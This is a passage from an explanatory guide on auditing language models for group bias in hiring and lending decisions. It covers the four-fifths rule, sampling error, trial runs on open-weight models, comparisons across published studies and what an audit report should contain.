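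The 0.80 threshold makes no allowance for sampling error. If two groups both have a true rate of 50% and the auditor collects 50 answers for each, the ratio will fall below 0.80 about a quarter of the time. With 200 answers each, this happens in about one audit in forty. When the numbers are "too small to be reliable", the regulation, as quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), says agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere, but an auditor of a language model can collect more answers by making more calls.

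*AgentFairBench* (2026) applied the rule to decisions by language models and found that one of 34 ratios was below 0.80. A Sonnet model selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The model's scores also favored the candidates with names typical of Black women. But the test used only 24 invented profiles, so the paper treats the ratio as a screening statistic, not a finding of adverse impact.

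The same caution applies to any group swap. A model that treats matched pairs identically can still reject one group far more often, and to check for that, an employer would need the selection rates of its actual applicants. The rule is also a hiring convention, so a bank that applies it to loans is using it outside its field.

The rule's status is changing. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines on selection procedures. The agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other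 agencies apply the guidelines. The underlying statute also remains in force. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) points out that the Civil Rights Act's disparate impact provisions still cover AI used in hiring.

### A trial run on open-weight models

Before spending the budget on a closed model, an auditor can rehearse the audit on models that reveal both measures.

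1. Choose at least three or four open-weight models, including one that gives nearly the same answer every time. If the closed model reasons before it answers, the trial models should too.
2. Ask every question exactly as planned for the closed model, with the same options and wordings. Record the output probabilities and the complete replies. For a reasoning model, use several hundred complete answers per version as the reference instead of the probabilities.
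3. Cut the answers to the number of calls the closed model's budget allows. If that is 50 per version, draw 50 at random from a larger set, compute the gap and repeat this a thousand times. For a model that answers without reasoning at temperature 1, a program can simulate the draws from the probabilities at no cost.
4. Check how often the reduced counts give the right direction, how far they miss the size of the gap, whether they rank the models correctly and which gaps they fail to detect.

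The auditor should set the pass mark before the trial. One reasonable mark is for the counts to detect any gap of 5 points or more in at least 80% of the repetitions.

This invented example has four models and 40 questions. Each question has two versions, and each version is asked 50 times, for a total of 4,000 calls per model. For simplicity, each model gives all 40 questions the same probabilities, and all four models favour the man. An audit detects a gap if the gap is significant at the 5% level and in the right direction.

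| Model (invented) | P(yes), man and woman | Log-odds gap | Gap in points | Audits that detect it | Audits with the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.2% and 55.0% | 0.3 | 7.3 | over 99% | almost none |
| B | 55.0% and 52.5% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 35% | 6% |
| C | 98.2% and 96.8% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 82% | almost none |
| D | 99.75% and 99.63% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10% | 20% |

The counts pass the suggested test, because they almost always detect A's gap and no other gap reaches 5 points. They are unreliable for B and usually miss D, even though D's log-odds gap is larger than A's.

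Whether missing D matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A bank whose applicants resemble the test cases would refuse about 12 more women than men in every 10,000, so it can accept missing D. An auditor looking for a hidden preference would need harder questions or threshold queries.

The ranking also depends on the measure. From most to least biased, the order is C, D, A, B in log-odds but A, B, C, D in percentage points. Even in percentage points, the counts would put C above B in about one audit in four, because their gaps differ by only 1 point. A report on these models could safely say that A has the largest gap in approvals, but it should not rank B and C.

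A thousand repetitions also help distinguish noise from faults. For a model without reasoning at temperature 1, the counted gaps should average to the gap in probabilities. If A's counted gap averaged 4 points instead of 7.3, more calls would not fix the difference, and the auditor should look for a parser error, replies that don't begin with the answer, or a temperature setting that the software ignored. Simulated draws cannot reveal these faults, so the trial also needs some real replies.

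### Why a good trial may not carry over

The trial shows how well counting works at the probabilities the open models have. A closed model may be more saturated, abstain more often for one group or give different answers to identical calls. The provider may also add instructions or filters. A pilot on the closed model can detect some of these differences. The trial on A is relevant if the closed model's "yes" shares look like A's, but C and D are better guides if nearly all its answers are "yes".

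Two control tests on the closed model can help check the measure. Asking the man's version twice and treating the second set of answers as the woman's should give a gap near zero. Adding a missed repayment to one version should lower its approvals. Passing the second test shows that the counts respond to a change that ought to matter, but they could still miss a much smaller effect of gender.

Open-weight models also differ too much from one another to predict a closed model's bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked four open-weight and three closed models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias and a description of the employer taken from Meta's careers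 pages. The table averages the published interview rates over the four instructions. The gaps and ratios come from the unrounded rates.

| Model | Access | White candidates | Black candidates | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | open | 33.9% | 45.5% | 11.6 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | open | 48.3% | 58.6% | 10.3 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 63.2% | 72.1% | 8.9 | 0.88 |
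| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 44.8% | 53.2% | 8.4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 56.1% | 62.7% | 6.6 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 81.2% | 85.1% | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 27B | open | 78.5% | 80.7% | 2.1 | 0.97 |

All seven models favoured Black candidates on average. The closed models' gaps fall between those of the open ones. The two sizes of Gemma 3 differ by more than 6 points, so one model is a poor substitute for another even within the same family. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

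The prompt mattered as much as the model. Without the company details, none of the seven models had an average race gap above about 2 points. Asking the closed models for brief reasoning before the answer largely removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Testers who use a simpler prompt than the employer's could therefore approve a method based on results that don't hold for the employer's prompt.

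For Mistral, adding the company details cut interview rates from about 87% to 40% and raised the race gap from 2.0 percentage points to 11.6, nearly sixfold. In log-odds, calculated from the average rates, the gap rose from 0.17 to 0.49, less than threefold. The bias did grow, but part of the increase in percentage points came from the drop in interview rates.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost every candidate under the top-10% instruction. Because of this saturation, Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main comparison. For a separate analysis of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning, they loosened the instruction until the model accepted 39% of candidates. They examined 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's stated group. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have been a substitute for counting the decisions.

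### Open and closed models in one table

Karvonen and Marks could compare the seven models because they measured each one by the difference in interview rates between groups. They examined the logits of "yes" and "no" only in a separate exploratory analysis of how bias arises inside the models.

Small samples still limit the comparison. The published percentages imply about 220 answers per group for the open models and 240 for the closed ones. The counts probably differ because the researchers removed nine very long résumés to save memory. GPT-4o's smallest race gap, 1.3 points, amounts to three extra interviews.

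Models can rank differently by percentage-point gap than by ratio, even when every model is measured by counted answers. Under one instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 11.3 points and a ratio of 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. Under the top-10% instruction, GPT-4o once had a smaller gap of 6.3 points but a ratio of 0.50, because it accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white ones. A shared table should therefore include the acceptance rates themselves.

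Other studies have used more than one measure. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models to rate government actions that restrict people's rights, from 1 for strong rejection to 5 for strong endorsement. They normalised the probabilities of the five digits where they could get logprobs, and otherwise drew ten samples at temperature 1.

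GPT-4o returned logprobs even though it is closed, while the companies hosting the open-weight Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models did not provide them. Whether a model was open or closed therefore did not determine whether logprobs were available. An auditor can still get logprobs from an open-weight model by running it on their own computer.

For a model that answers directly, averaging ten samples gives the same expected rating as reading the probabilities, so mixing the two methods should have little effect on a mean rating over many scenarios. It matters more for the shape of the distribution, since ten samples will miss a rating with a 5% probability about 60% of the time. Samway and colleagues also compared the distribution of ratings with that of written answers. Mixing the methods does not obviously explain their result, because the two models with the closest match were Qwen 2.5, which returned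 logprobs, and Qwen3 235B, which did not.

Comparing one model's logprobs with another's sampled answers can be seriously misleading when the gap between groups is small. Suppose two identical models give "yes" a probability of 99.8% for a male applicant and 99.0% for a female applicant. An auditor who reads the first model's logprobs finds a log-odds gap of 1.6. If the auditor samples ten answers per applicant from the second model, all twenty will be "yes" in almost nine audits out of ten, and the model will appear unbiased.

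*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) used measures that differ more from each other. The study tested stereotypes about caste, religion and other groups in India, in six languages. For six open models, the score was the difference in loss between a stereotyped and an opposite completion, where loss is the average negative logprob of the tokens. The four closed models were embedding models, which turn text into vectors and do not answer questions. For these, the study compared how closely the vector for a group's name pointed in the direction of each kind of word.

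Bhatnagar warns that the two scales "cannot be directly compared" and compares only patterns within each set. The study reports that English produced the least bias in open models and the most in closed ones. No model was scored on both scales, so the reversal could come from the type of model or from the measure. The result for open models is also uncertain, because English scored significantly lower than the other five languages in pairwise tests but had the third highest average score of the six.

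The average score is also biased upward, because Bhatnagar set negative differences to zero before averaging. Suppose a model has no overall preference and its differences follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 3. It would score about 1.2, which Bhatnagar classes as moderate bias.

A table that includes any closed model should use the answer measure for every model, with the same questions, options, parser and number of calls. The number of calls should match because fewer calls produce larger gaps by chance. Using the answer measure loses some precision for open-weight models, but their probabilities can go in a separately labeled table. Differences in the providers' sampling settings can still affect the comparison.

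### What to report

Another auditor should be able to repeat the audit from the report, and a reader should be able to tell what it could have missed. The report should include:

- The exact model version. Havinga gives the identifiers jev-1.14.0 and jev-1.13.0, which is more useful than "Jev" because the service may later run a different version.
- The dates of the calls and the company that hosted the model. Samway and colleagues give both, along with the numerical precision at which many of the hosts ran the open-weight models.
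- The temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and system prompt, with a note of any setting the auditor could not change or the API ignored.
- The number of questions, calls per version and total calls.
- Every wording in full, including the order of the options, with a separate result for the wording the application uses.
- The shares of "yes", "no", "unsure", refused and unreadable replies for each group.
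- The smallest gap the audit could detect with 80% power, and whether that figure applies only to the questions asked or to similar decisions in general.
- The result of the trial run, including any gaps that the counts missed.

The last two items matter most when an audit finds no significant bias. In the earlier design, with 70 questions and 50 calls per version, the smallest detectable gap was 3.7 points. If the man's approval rate came out 1.2 points higher, the 95% interval would run from 1.4 points in the woman's favour to 3.8 points in the man's. The audit could then accurately report no significant bias even if the bank were refusing three more women than men for every hundred applicants of each sex.
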